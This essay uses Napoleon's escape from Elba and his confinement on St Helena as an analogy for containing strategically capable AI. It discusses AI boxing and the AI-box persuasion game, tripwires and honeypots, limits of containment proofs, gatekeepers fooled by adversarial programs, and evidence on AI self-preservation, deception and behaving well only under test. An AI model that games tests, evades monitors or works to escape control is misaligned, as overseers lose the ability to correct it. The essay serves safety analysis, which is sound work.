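# What the detention of deposed rulers teaches about containing strategically capable AI

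## What is being compared: captive rulers and confined AI systems

Napoleon Bonaparte, emperor of the French from 1804, was twice the captive of the powers that defeated him. In 1814 they gave him Elba, an island off the coast of Tuscany, and after ten months he sailed back to France and took the throne again. In 1815 the British shipped him to St Helena, in the middle of the South Atlantic, where he died after five and a half years. He was the same man on both islands, though older and eventually sick on the second, so much of the difference in outcome must come from how his captors held him and what was happening outside.

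AI developers may face a comparable problem, because their most capable systems can plan, write software and work unsupervised for long stretches, and might use those abilities to work against the limits their operators set. Deposed rulers are among the few prisoners in history who were skilled strategists, had followers at large and could change the course of events by getting free. Their captivity is therefore a sensible place to look for ways confinement goes wrong.

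Napoleon began as an artillery officer, became a general during the French Revolution, seized power in 1799 and then dominated much of Europe for over a decade. A coalition that included Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain forced him to abdicate in April 1814. The Treaty of Fontainebleau gave him Elba to rule as a tiny state of his own. He left it on 26 February 1815, entered Paris on 20 March and governed France until the British and Prussian armies defeated him at Waterloo, in present-day Belgium, on 18 June. He abdicated again four days later. He reached St Helena in October 1815 and died there on 5 May 1821, aged 51. The doctors who performed the autopsy attributed his death to stomach cancer.

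### The parts of a containment regime

A containment regime is the arrangement that keeps a captive from regaining power. Its five parts are the place, the guards, the rules on communication, the legal terms, and the captor's willingness to keep paying for it all.

Barriers are whatever the captive would have to cross, such as walls, sea or distance. Guards watch the captive and can stop an attempt. They are also the most likely insiders, meaning people trusted with access who may help the captive, knowingly or not. An information channel is any route by which the captive receives news or sends messages, whether the captor permits it or doesn't know about it. Outside allies are people, groups, states or (in the AI case) machines beyond the captor's control that want the captive free or act for it. Captors do not create this part of the regime and can only deter the allies, watch them or cut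 them off. Finally, the terms are what the captive gets for staying and stands to lose by leaving.

A regime *failed* if the captive got out, regained power, or started a war from inside. Otherwise it *held*. This test combines four things that can occur separately.

A ruler's confinement can be judged by four measures. The first is whether his body stays inside the perimeter. The second is whether his messages do, since a man who cannot leave a house may still write, dictate or bribe. A smuggled letter is not a failure by the first measure, though it may be a step towards one. The third is his political effect, which requires neither an escape nor a letter, because people can plot and riot in the name of a prisoner who knows nothing about it. The fourth is how long the confinement lasts. The settlement of 1814 was meant to last for Napoleon's life but lasted ten months. The one on St Helena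 had to last only until 1821, because he died young, and nobody can know whether it would have held until he was seventy-five.

### The AI terms

The definitions here closely follow *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries helped to guide. A *model* is a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks, and most current models learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The *weights* are the numbers that this learning produces. They largely determine what the model does, and anyone who has a copy of them can run it. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, and many can run at once. An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps with tools, for example by running programs, sending messages or handing tasks to other agents. A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program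 from reaching anything outside it.

*AI control* refers to safeguards meant to keep a system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. Alignment aims for a system that does not try to do such harm. The two can partly substitute for each other, because a misaligned system may still be under control if its safeguards are good enough. Bengio and colleagues call AI control a "nascent" field.

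With these terms, the held/failed test roughly carries over to AI. The captive's body corresponds to the model's weights and running instances, his messages to its outputs, and his political effect to whatever people and other programs do because of those outputs. The fit is loose, most obviously because a model, unlike a ruler, can be in two places at once.

A "strategically capable" AI system here means one that can plan over long periods, model its keepers and choose when to act. Bengio and colleagues list a similar ability for each of these among those that a loss of human control would involve. Agentic capability is the ability to make plans and carry them out despite obstacles. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what people believe and want. Situational awareness is the ability to use information about oneself and one's setting, including whether a test is under way. A system that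 can recognize tests can behave well during them and differently at other times.

In February 2026 the same authors judged that agents could not yet operate independently for long enough to cause a serious loss of control. At the time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. But the length of the tasks they could complete had been doubling about every seven months, and the judgement was soon out of date. By the end of the year, leading agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

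### The idea of boxing an AI

People were writing about how to confine a machine mind decades before anyone had built one. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, considered whether that condition could be met. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler had argued that people could hold such machines behind rules or physical barriers and safely use what they produced. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in their house with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that an hour for the masters is more than a century for the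 captive. Sooner or later, he argued, the captive would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

Vinge's argument rests on an imagined prisoner and a speed advantage that he stipulates. He does identify a problem for anyone who holds a useful captive, which is that the channel that makes the captive useful may also give him a chance to escape.

Vinge's prisoner gets out by being helpful. A cruder worry is that the AI would simply persuade its keeper to release it, and in 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this scenario into a game. One person plays the AI and another the gatekeeper, and they type to each other for at least two hours. The AI player may not offer real-world bribes and wins only if the gatekeeper freely decides to release it. Neither may reveal what they said unless both agree. Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists five games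 by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, and reports that the AI player got out in many of them but not all.

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right because no machine took part and outsiders cannot examine the conversations. The rules also let one gatekeeper decide alone whether to release the AI and forbid that person to consult real friends, so the results apply to a lone keeper and hardly at all to an institution. Yudkowsky suggested that someone else try a variant with a committee of gatekeepers.

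The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as an entity smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom distinguishes attempts to shape such a system's goals from attempts to limit what it can do, which he calls capability control. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises the four kinds of capability control. *Boxing* restricts the system's physical and informational contact with the world. *Incentives* make it depend on rewards from humans. *Stunting* gives it inferior hardware or data. *Tripwires* are preset triggers that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. An online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, adds that developers might pair tripwires with "honey pots", tempting opportunities meant to expose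 a system with bad intentions. The guide also notes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem mostly to gain time, since developers are left with a system they dare not use fully while someone less careful builds another.

Most of the methods on this list have counterparts in the nineteenth-century detention of rulers. Boxing corresponds to holding a prisoner across the sea and censoring the post, incentives to the terms of captivity, and tripwires to alarm guns. Stunting loosely resembles keeping newspapers from a prisoner. But the list leaves out outside supporters who want the captive freed and guards who change their minds, and the history of captive rulers has a good deal to teach about both.

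### What the 2021 proof shows

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether running any program R with any input D would harm people. Given another program T and input I, one could write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T finishes, so anyone with the checker could determine whether any given program finishes or runs forever. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can solve, so the checker cannot exist.

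Extending this argument to superintelligence requires assuming that the machine can run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world, and that it can harm people.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm *and lets it act otherwise*. This requires never making a mistake in either direction, which is much harder than keeping the machine locked up. Their proof does not rule out a keeper who prevents harm by blocking every output, though that keeper gives up whatever the machine was for. They also concede that approximate checks remain possible, with an error rate that can be as small as one likes but never zero.

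The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, objected within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but disputes how widely it applies. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, people can prove things about a particular program even though no checker works for arbitrary programs, especially if its designers made it checkable and did not let it run arbitrary subroutines. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop the same point in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*: an AI assembled only from operations already proven safe can carry a guarantee that nobody could give for an arbitrary one. However, developers train today's leading models instead of assembling them from proven parts. CSER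 also acknowledges that a program which is predictable in principle may still surprise everyone in practice.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a gatekeeper who must decide whether to let programs run. Watching a program will catch a forbidden act when it happens, but no set of rules that a machine can check will clear every safe program. The gatekeeper can have a narrower list that includes every program he is obliged to admit and none he must refuse, provided his obligations are modest enough, but that list will leave out some harmless programs.

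Pérez-Acle also measured how often this difficulty arises in practice. Only 1.6% of 2.2 million randomly generated programs were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps missed none of the unsafe ones whose status could be settled. But when programs were written to defeat the particular gatekeeper examining them, seven of eight gatekeepers were wrong every time. Only the one that ran the program for its whole allotted time judged it correctly. These are toy programs, and the theorem gives no probability of harm from any real system. Still, the contrast matters for strategic captives, because a captive who knows how his keepers judge him corresponds to a program written to defeat its gatekeeper. He can choose when to act, so ten quiet months give his keepers little evidence of what he will do.

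### What an analogy can supply

Historical cases have an advantage over Vinge's invented prisoner because they include events that nobody would have thought to put in a thought experiment, such as a quarrel between two captors or a guard who had once served under the prisoner. A historical case can show that a particular failure is possible, which raises questions for designers of AI safeguards, such as who checks the guards and what happens if the captor breaks his side of the bargain.

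The comparison cannot supply a probability that a confined AI system will escape. Well-documented captive rulers are few and not a random sample, and dramatic escapes are written about more than uneventful captivities. The cases are not independent either, since the men who planned Napoleon's confinement on St Helena had his escape from Elba fresh in mind. Even a reliable escape rate for rulers would not apply to software. Napoleon's two exiles differed in distance, legal standing, guards and rules on letters, so they cannot show on their own which difference prevented a second escape. Other captives help with that, because a pattern that recurs under different captors in different centuries is less likely to be an accident of Napoleon's career.

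The analogy also assumes that the captive wants freedom. This is nearly always true of deposed rulers, but most AI systems are not known to want it. Here, an AI system "wants" freedom if it persistently tends to act in ways that get around its limits, whether or not it has feelings. The comparison with captive rulers concerns systems that have this tendency.

In theory, a system that pursues almost any goal hard enough will find it useful to keep running, gather resources and resist interference. The experimental evidence is weaker. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies by how well each measured what it set out to measure and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for self-preservation and strategic deception "weakly plausible", and the evidence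 on systems copying themselves "speculative", because the two studies they had conflicted. They leaned against concluding that models have situational awareness, since a model may recite facts about itself that it has only memorised. Bengio and colleagues gave more weight to experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested, and were more confident that the ability is real.

The grades in Uuk and colleagues' review rate the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. The review covers models from mid-2025 or earlier, so it does not assess the systems of late 2026. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties may never be available, because no responsible researcher would set up the conditions needed to get it.

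## Napoleon on Elba: a confinement that failed

The Allies who defeated Napoleon in 1814 never called him a prisoner. Their representatives and his signed the Treaty of Fontainebleau in Paris on 11 April, and Hansard, the record of British parliamentary proceedings, prints all twenty-one articles. The third gave him Elba for life, in full sovereignty. The sixteenth promised him a corvette, a small warship that would carry him to the island and then belong to him, and the seventeenth let him take 400 volunteers as a guard. In return he renounced every claim to rule France, Italy or anywhere else. No article required him to stay on Elba, restricted his letters or visitors, or assigned anyone to monitor where he was.

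The sea was the only barrier. Neil Campbell, the British commissioner on Elba and the main witness to what happened there, put the channel between the island and the Italian coast at four to five miles in his journal, *Napoleon at Fontainebleau and Elba*, which his nephew published in 1869. The island produced little besides wine, so boats from all over Italy brought food into Portoferraio, the capital, almost hourly. Napoleon had four armed vessels of his own and the island's iron mines had seventeen more. He also put soldiers on Pianosa, an island to the south, and on Palmaiola, a rock in the channel where the French had left some guns. Campbell noticed that each outpost gave Napoleon a pretext for leaving Elba, so his absence need not alarm anyone.

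Napoleon's guards were his own men, and their job was to keep intruders out. Campbell estimated that Napoleon had 600 soldiers of the Old Guard (the veteran core of his army), 100 Polish lancers, 300 Corsicans and 50 gendarmes.

Britain sent one officer, Colonel Campbell, a Scot still in bandages from the fighting of March 1814. Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, instructed him to treat Napoleon with respect, help secure his "asylum" on the island, and stay on if Napoleon thought a British officer useful for protection against insult or attack. In effect, the only official observer was a sort of bodyguard, and Napoleon could decide how long he stayed. Campbell did not know the treaty's terms until his Austrian, Russian and Prussian colleagues told him.

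At first Napoleon took Campbell riding and had him to dinner. After the Congress of Vienna met in the autumn of 1814, Napoleon used court etiquette to keep him at a distance. By winter Campbell could get an interview only by asking for one just before he left the island or just after he returned. This gave Campbell a reason to keep leaving, and he made frequent trips to Tuscany.

Campbell had no ship of his own. A British warship cruised between Civitavecchia and Genoa and called at Elba when its captain chose. Two French frigates and some smaller vessels patrolled between Corsica, Capraia and Livorno, and Campbell considered them the best safeguard against an escape. One of their captains, the Chevalier de Garat, later pleaded that his orders forbade him to anchor at Elba and that he had no scouting craft and no informants ashore.

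### February 1815

Campbell left Elba on 16 February in HMS *Partridge*, a small warship under Captain Adye, partly to see a doctor in Florence about his growing deafness. Adye was to bring him back from Livorno ten days later. One of Napoleon's vessels, the *Étoile*, sailed out of Portoferraio with them. Campbell later heard that it had gone round to the island's other fortress, Porto Longone, loaded military stores and salt meat, and returned.

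In Florence, Campbell confided his worries to Cooke, an under-secretary of state who had just come from the Congress. Cooke told him that Napoleon was "quite forgotten in Europe". Campbell began to wonder whether living so close to Napoleon had made him exaggerate.

The *Partridge* returned to Portoferraio about midnight on the 23rd. At daylight on the 24th Napoleon's brig, the *Inconstant*, put to sea. The captain of the port said she was going to Livorno for repairs, which was plausible because a gale had driven her ashore in January. Adye landed at nine and called on General Bertrand, the head of Napoleon's household. Bertrand asked particularly about Campbell's movements and when he would return, and Adye told him. Adye also saw soldiers of the Guard carrying earth and planting trees in front of their barracks. He sailed at two in the afternoon, and at about five was "rather surprised"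 to see the *Inconstant* coming back from the south with the *Étoile* and a smaller boat. Campbell later guessed that the *Partridge*'s arrival had frightened Napoleon into thinking the British had discovered his plan.

On the 25th Adye tried to land on Palmaiola, but the guard turned him away. At six that evening, on his way to Livorno, he could see the *Inconstant* at anchor in the harbour.

Campbell decided afterwards that the gardening was a ruse. About thirty soldiers had been shaping beds and laying gravel walks on the 24th, and he supposed that they went on all through the 25th to give the spies on the island something harmless to report. He may be right, but his only evidence is the timing, and Napoleon had been planting trees along the roads for weeks. Someone watching the soldiers work could not have told whether the gardening was a ruse.

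Campbell spent the morning of the 26th at Livorno with Mariotti, the French consul, comparing reports from their informants. The most worrying was an eight-day-old letter from Ricci, who acted as British vice-consul on Elba. Saddlers were working on the lancers' equipment. Several vessels seemed to have loaded stores and salt provisions. Cases of silver belonging to Napoleon's sister Pauline had come ashore at Livorno, and a merchant on Elba had ordered the charter of a British ship, then cancelled it on the 25th. Campbell and Mariotti concluded that Napoleon was about to leave with his troops. Adye arrived early that afternoon and said he had noticed nothing extraordinary. Campbell boarded the *Partridge* at eight in the evening, but there was no wind and the ship could not sail until about four in the morning.

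By then Napoleon had gone. Grattan, an English visitor whom Adye had landed on the 24th, described the day to Campbell. At about three in the afternoon the soldiers and townspeople suddenly became busy, and soon the gates of Portoferraio closed. Ricci wanted to take the news to the mainland, but every boat was under embargo and he could not get one at any price. At seven the troops marched down to the water without music and boarded the ships. At nine Napoleon followed in his sister's small carriage, and the ships moved out under oars. Grattan could hardly believe it and hired a boat to make sure. He saw Napoleon pacing the deck of the *Inconstant* in a grey coat, and left when an officer ordered him away.

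The flotilla had seven vessels: the 18-gun *Inconstant*, the *Étoile*, the half-decked *Caroline* and four small coasting craft. Napoleon also seized a French merchant brig that had put into port by chance. Campbell estimated that the ships carried 1,050 soldiers and about a hundred civilians.

The calm that kept Campbell in Livorno also kept Napoleon close to Elba. On Monday the 27th people on the island could still see his ships at two or three in the afternoon, and officials on Capraia watched them all day. The *Partridge*, coming the other way, passed the French brig *Zéphyr*, whose crew had spoken with the crew of the *Inconstant* at sea. Campbell reckoned from this that he must have come nearly within sight of the flotilla. A minister later told Parliament that, by Napoleon's own account, a ship stopped him on the voyage, but the soldiers had gone below, nothing about the vessel looked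 suspicious, and he went on his way.

Campbell went ashore at Portoferraio on the morning of the 28th. He told Adye to assume he was under arrest if he was not back in two hours. The sentries on the walls were local militia, so he knew at once that the Guard had left. Pauline hinted that her brother was bound for France. Campbell smiled and assured her that he was going to Naples, where Napoleon's brother-in-law Joachim Murat was king.

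Back on board, Campbell made a better guess about where Napoleon was going. Napoleon had taken horses, guns and a crowd of civilians, none of them much use in Naples, and had spent nearly a whole day moving north. Campbell therefore expected him to land near the frontier between France and Piedmont and raise a revolt in Italy. Adye thought Naples more likely but gave way, and they set course for Antibes.

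At two in the morning on 1 March they met Garat's frigate, the *Fleur-de-Lys*, north of Corsica. Garat had not heard of the escape. He said he had been near Capraia on the Monday and had seen no flotilla, which persuaded Campbell that Napoleon might be hiding among the small islands. The *Partridge* turned back to search them while Garat went on to Antibes. At about midday the same day, Napoleon landed on the beach at Golfe-Juan, just west of Antibes. Campbell first heard a report of the landing on 5 March, from a passing ship.

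He blamed the meeting with Garat for the loss of a "glorious chance" to destroy the flotilla. This is hard to accept, because Napoleon landed ten hours after the two ships met, and the *Partridge* still had roughly a hundred miles to cover in light winds.

### Campbell's two admissions

Two sentences in the journal matter more than the rest of the chase. Campbell wrote that he had known "well" that Napoleon could use his ships to leave on any day, "without any chance of my preventing him". He also wrote that there would have been "no positive criminality" in anything Napoleon did before the troops began to embark. From the closing of the gates to the departure he counted six hours. A keeper who had to wait for an offence would therefore have had one afternoon and evening in which to act, inside a locked town with no boats. (Tripwires for AI systems, the preset triggers described earlier,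 raise the same question of what counts as an early enough sign.)

Campbell had an interest in saying both things. People in Italy took him for Napoleon's gaoler, and feeling on the Continent was so strong after the escape that ministers thought it unwise to post him to the headquarters of any Allied army. He could not be blamed for having been in Florence if the escape was impossible to prevent.

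Still, the treaty supports Campbell's claim that he could not have stopped Napoleon. Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, supported it too. According to Hansard, he told the Lords on 12 April that Napoleon commanded all the soldiers and police on the island and would no doubt have arrested Campbell. Napoleon does seem to have cared where Campbell was, since Bertrand asked Adye about it and Napoleon embarked while both Campbell and the *Partridge* were away. Campbell's presence might have delayed the escape by a few days, perhaps until his next trip to Tuscany.

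The claim that there was no offence needs more qualification. Most of the preparations had an innocent use. For months Napoleon's vessels had been moving guns, ammunition and provisions from Porto Longone to Portoferraio, so another cargo attracted no notice. But the treaty allowed a guard of 400 men, and Campbell put the Old Guard alone at 600. Napoleon had also been secretly sending officers to Corsica and Italy to find recruits. Campbell called this a breach of good faith and thought it had given the Allies "ample cause" to seize Napoleon many months earlier.

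A lawyer for Napoleon could answer that a sovereign may raise whatever troops he likes, and that the article limited only the guard he brought from France. But the Allies had grounds to protest long before February. Nobody was responsible for counting the soldiers or had decided what to do if there were too many. On 26 February Campbell and Mariotti were convinced that Napoleon was preparing to leave, but neither had orders for that case. Campbell intended to ask Adye to intercept any of Napoleon's vessels found carrying troops or military stores, and to destroy them if they resisted. He and Adye would have been acting entirely on their own responsibility.

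### The quarrel in Parliament

When news of the escape reached London, ministers gave several accounts of what the navy had been doing. On 4 April 1815 an MP asked Castlereagh what had been done to prevent the escape. According to Hansard, Castlereagh replied that cruisers had been stationed off Elba "with that view". Another member, Wynn, said he understood that naval officers thought they had no authority to interfere with Napoleon even if they saw him at sea, and asked whether this was correct. Castlereagh said he did not mean to argue the question. Wynn pressed him for an answer, but Castlereagh did not give one.

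Ministers also spoke of an "understanding" with the navy. One of them, Bathurst, said on 20 April that officers were to stop Napoleon if they found him in a situation that proved he meant to break the treaty. That same evening, according to Hansard, Castlereagh said that nothing on the face of the treaty put the Allies in a position to watch Napoleon at all, and that naval officers had received no instructions to do so. James Mackintosh, a lawyer in the opposition, identified the problem. If a captain could lawfully act on an understanding, ministers could lawfully have put it in a written order, and a written order might have worked.

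Abercrombie, another opposition member, had brought that evening's motion, which called on the government to publish its instructions to the navy and any warnings it had received. He argued that Britain had a right to watch Napoleon and every reason to use it. The treaty was meant to keep Napoleon from disturbing France. Napoleon had no resources on Elba to invade with, so the only danger was that he would appear in person before his old army, and a treaty meant to prevent that must allow the other parties to watch his movements. If the text was defective, Abercrombie said, they could have negotiated a better one with Napoleon, as with any other sovereign.

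Charles Grant, speaking for the government, replied that Napoleon had given up his throne and army relying on the treaty, and that demanding new terms once he was powerless would have broken it.

Mackintosh cited the precedent of Dunkirk. The Treaty of Utrecht required France to demolish the town's fortifications in 1713, and English commissioners lived there to check that it did. The French resented them, but for about eighty years nobody called the arrangement an invasion of French independence. The example shows that inspectors and sovereignty can coexist. It also shows that governments that wanted inspectors wrote them into the treaty, which nobody did in 1814. Castlereagh therefore had the stronger argument that there was no right to inspect or detain Napoleon on his own island. But Abercrombie was right that a navy needs no treaty to keep a ship in open water and watch what leaves a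 harbour.

A captain's powers after a sighting were less clear. Liverpool had told the Lords that in peacetime the navy could not search even a fishing boat. When pressed, he allowed an exception where an officer had information that Napoleon was aboard a particular ship. Bathurst went further, saying that Campbell would have tried to stop Napoleon by force if he had caught up and been satisfied of his intentions. By the ministers' own account, then, the law did not protect the flotilla on 27 February. The navy had no ship in the right place whose captain knew that the flotilla was Napoleon's.

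The stronger part of Abercrombie's case was his argument that there was good reason to watch Napoleon. Ministers justified the generous terms of 1814 by saying that the French army was still devoted to him. If so, Abercrombie said, Napoleon must have gone to Elba hoping to return, and ministers must have known it. Mackintosh added that the Allies were to blame either way, for creating the danger if they had granted the terms freely, or for then neglecting it if they had been forced to grant them.

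Castlereagh answered that the real security lay in the attachment of the French people and army to their restored Bourbon king, Louis XVIII, who had by then fled to Ghent. Other ministers complained that their critics were judging with hindsight, since the newspapers had printed the treaty a year before and no one in Parliament had objected. That was a fair criticism of the opposition, but it hardly excuses the ministers, whose job was to think the matter through.

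Castlereagh's practical defence, made earlier in the month, was that even the whole British fleet could not have sealed the island. On the 20th he added that extra cruisers would at most have decided whether Napoleon landed with his small guard or alone. This is convincing as a claim about one man slipping away at night in a merchant ship. Liverpool also pointed out that only four ships of the line, the largest class of warship, remained in the Mediterranean.

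But Napoleon left with more than a thousand men, in a string of vessels that hardly moved for most of a day, in full view of two islands. Elliot, an opposition member, thought a couple of English frigates could have caught him, and in those conditions they would have had a fair chance. Abercrombie argued that being unable to seal an island is no reason to leave it unwatched. The encounter with the *Zéphyr* suggests, though, that more ships would have achieved little without better orders and more recent information.

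Castlereagh also gave too little attention to the difference between landing with a guard and landing alone. A single general of police might have arrested Napoleon if he had landed alone. Nobody can say whether he would have risked going by himself, or whether it would have mattered, given that the troops sent against him joined him on the road to Paris. The House rejected Abercrombie's motion by 149 votes to 65.

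### Why the Allies agreed to such terms

Castlereagh had disliked the arrangement from the start. In a despatch of 13 April 1814, which Hansard also prints, he explained that he had reached Paris on the evening of the 10th and found the treaty about to be signed. Tsar Alexander of Russia had already promised Napoleon a pension and a safe asylum on Elba while his allies were absent, and withdrawing the offer would have meant breaking the Tsar's word.

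Napoleon was still at Fontainebleau among soldiers who largely remained faithful to him, and many officers felt that honour required a decent settlement for him before they left. Talleyrand, who led France's provisional government, told Castlereagh that he wanted above all to avoid anything resembling a civil war, and that he needed such a settlement to bring the army over. Castlereagh gave way, but Britain formally accepted only the territorial clauses.

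Castlereagh would have preferred somewhere other than Elba, but he could find no other place that offered the "security" Napoleon insisted on for himself without raising equal objections. Campbell's instructions and the clause on the Barbary states of North Africa, whose ships preyed on Mediterranean trade, also dealt with Napoleon's safety. Most of what the Allies wrote down about safety on Elba was therefore about protecting Napoleon from other people.

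A year later, politicians disagreed about how much force Napoleon had in April 1814. Opposition speakers put his army near Paris at between 20,000 and 50,000 men, against about 140,000 Allied troops. Liverpool replied that Napoleon also had armies in the south of France and in Italy and held fortresses across Germany and the Low Countries, and that making him a prisoner would have meant fighting on. Both descriptions can be true. The Allies would very probably have won, but no one could predict how many lives would be lost, and they valued a quick peace highly.

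That explains why Napoleon got an island, a title and an income, but not why the treaty contained nothing about inspection or what would happen if he left. The Marquess of Lansdowne asked in the Lords why the Allies had not stipulated that they would intercept him if he tried to escape. Most likely they were in a hurry. They settled the terms within days, when they most wanted his signature and he still had something to withhold. Afterwards, as Grant said, they could not tighten the terms without breaking faith.

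### Ranking the causes

Napoleon escaped from Elba mainly because nobody had both the duty and the power to keep him there. That alone would have been enough. Even without his brig and his thousand soldiers, he could have boarded a merchant ship, as Castlereagh pointed out, and no one on the island could lawfully have stopped him.

The next factor was Napoleon's command of Elba, which let him shut the gates, hold every boat in port and keep Ricci from raising the alarm. This would probably also have been enough, unless warships with clear orders had been waiting outside the harbour. In that case, locking the town would only have hidden his departure for a few hours.

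Napoleon's ships and soldiers made it easier for him to leave Elba as an invading force and much harder for a local official to arrest him when he landed. They also made him easier to spot at sea, so a determined patrol might have intercepted him.

The short distance mattered mainly because it left no time for a response. The British commander at Genoa received Campbell's despatch on 2 March and had troops moving by the 3rd, but Napoleon had already landed on the 1st. The five-mile crossing would not by itself have let him escape if his guards had answered to someone else.

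Campbell's absence, Cooke's complacency and the false trail at Capraia mattered least, affecting the date of the escape and the course of the pursuit. Napoleon's unpaid pension and his fear that the Allies would move him somewhere more remote help explain why he wanted to leave, but the terms of 1814 left him able to escape whenever he chose.

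## Napoleon on St Helena: a confinement that held

British ministers began planning Napoleon's second exile before they had him in custody. He surrendered on 15 July 1815 to the captain of HMS *Bellerophon*, which was blockading the French port of Rochefort, and hoped to retire to a country house near London. According to *Napoleon on St Helena* (2024), a chapter in a history of the island, the cabinet wanted above all to avoid another Elba. Before the *Bellerophon* left Rochefort, Lord Liverpool told Castlereagh that they would not hold Napoleon on English soil. The historian Mike Dash quotes Liverpool's assurance to his colleagues that on St Helena "all intrigue would be impossible".

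St Helena is a volcanic island of 46 square miles, about 1,200 miles west of Africa and 2,000 miles east of Brazil. The East India Company, the trading corporation that ruled much of India, owned the island and kept it as a fortress on the sea route home. *Sir Hudson Lowe and the East India Company*, a study based mainly on the island's own records, concludes that St Helena was chosen chiefly because the Company could control shipping there by turning neutral vessels away. American ships were the exception, since they had a treaty right to take on water at the island. When Britain and the United States ratified a commercial convention later in 1815, the British added a declaration, printed in The Gazette, that closed the island to all ships except the Company's.

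The Company's chairman agreed to lend the island but was less confident than Liverpool. He said that escape was very easy, refused to take responsibility for the prisoner, and warned that the Company's soldiers were so unreliable that the Crown would have to send its own.

### From the house outwards

From December 1815, Napoleon lived at Longwood, a house on a plateau about 1,800 feet above the sea. It was nearly five miles from Jamestown, the port, according to *A St. Helena Who's Who* (Chaplin, 1914), a directory of the island during the captivity. Sir Hudson Lowe, a lieutenant-general, arrived as governor in April 1816 and ran the captivity until Napoleon's death.

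A ravine cut the plateau off from the rest of the island. The Marquis de Montchenu, whom the French king sent to observe the captivity, wrote that the only way in was a neck of land less than twenty feet wide, which fifty men could hold against ten thousand. An infantry regiment with artillery camped beside it. Small detachments ringed the grounds by day, each in sight of the next, and at night the sentries stood so close together that they almost touched, to stop Napoleon from slipping out and strangers from getting in. Visitors needed a pass and had to leave before nightfall. Dash adds that guards questioned and searched them.

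A British captain, the orderly officer, lived at Longwood and was supposed to see Napoleon twice a day. The officer could not have stopped an escape, but he could have raised the alarm within hours, while a boat was still near the island. This safeguard worked badly. *Forsyth's History of the Captivity of Napoleon at St. Helena*, an 1853 Spectator review of a book drawn from Lowe's papers, concluded that the inspection could "hardly be said to have been enforced at all".

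The magazine printed parts of the journal of Captain Nicholls, the orderly officer in 1819. On 3 April he had not seen Napoleon since 25 March. Later that month he spent nearly twelve hours on his feet before he saw Napoleon in the garden, and on another day he thought he saw him stropping a razor. Napoleon had holes in the billiard-room windows for his spyglass and could watch Nicholls through them. General Montholon, one of Napoleon's companions in exile, suggested that Nicholls look through the keyhole, but Nicholls refused.

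In August 1819 Lowe ordered the officer to force his way to Napoleon's room if he had not seen Napoleon by ten in the morning. Napoleon answered that he would rather die. According to Montholon, Lowe withdrew the order within a week. The Spectator says that the household then found ways for the officer to see Napoleon. Both accounts can be true if the threat alone was enough to make the household cooperate.

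Napoleon could ride alone within set limits, but a British officer had to accompany him beyond them. The escort made it harder for him to study the coast or talk privately to islanders. Soon after his arrival he galloped away from Captain Poppleton, the first orderly officer, who lost him and reported it to Admiral Cockburn, then in charge. Cockburn laughed and said that his ships were so well placed that the devil himself could not get off the island. Napoleon disliked the escort and largely gave up riding, which made another safeguard harder to carry out, because later orderly officers had fewer chances to see him.

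Selin, in *Could Napoleon have escaped from St. Helena?*, quotes Alexander Beatson, the island's governor from 1808 to 1813, on the cliffs that surrounded it. They rose from 600 to more than 1,200 feet, and ships' boats could land at only four places: Jamestown, Rupert's Bay and Lemon Valley in the north, and Sandy Bay in the south. Montchenu counted two. Batteries covered all four, and all but Sandy Bay had furnaces for heating shot. Fishermen also used a few steep paths down to the sea, which Beatson thought a stranger could hardly manage at night.

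The Company had fortified the island against an enemy fleet, so these defences were better at stopping an armed rescue than one man climbing down a cliff. In 1818 an American newspaper, *Niles' Weekly Register*, printed a sailor's story that he had swum ashore, climbed the rocks past the guards and visited some of Napoleon's servants, though nothing Selin cites confirms it.

Signal stations on the heights, which islanders called telegraphs, passed visual messages across the island. Beatson claimed that lookouts could spot a ship sixty miles away, and Montchenu claimed that Lowe could learn where Napoleon was within two minutes. The stations warned of approaching rescuers and of the captive's movements. But they depended on clear weather, and Las Cases, another of Napoleon's companions, joked that the posts on the peaks were usually lost in cloud.

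Montchenu described two brigs circling the island day and night and frigates covering the landing places. Dash puts the squadron at 11 ships. The Spectator doubted that the naval force was ever quite sufficient, though it did not say how many ships were needed.

Admiral Malcolm, who succeeded Cockburn, issued 28 articles to his officers, which the antiquarian bookseller Inlibris describes in *All is well with respect to General Bonaparte*. He forbade them to sleep ashore, keep boats moored at the shore, sail from the island after sunset, buy fish in open water or communicate with anyone detained at Longwood. Food boats had come and gone almost hourly on Elba, but Malcolm treated every small boat as a possible means of escape.

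The British also put garrisons on Ascension and Tristan da Cunha, uninhabited islands hundreds of miles away, to stop rescuers from using them as bases. Dash reports that the marines who landed on Ascension found a message on the beach wishing the emperor eternal life.

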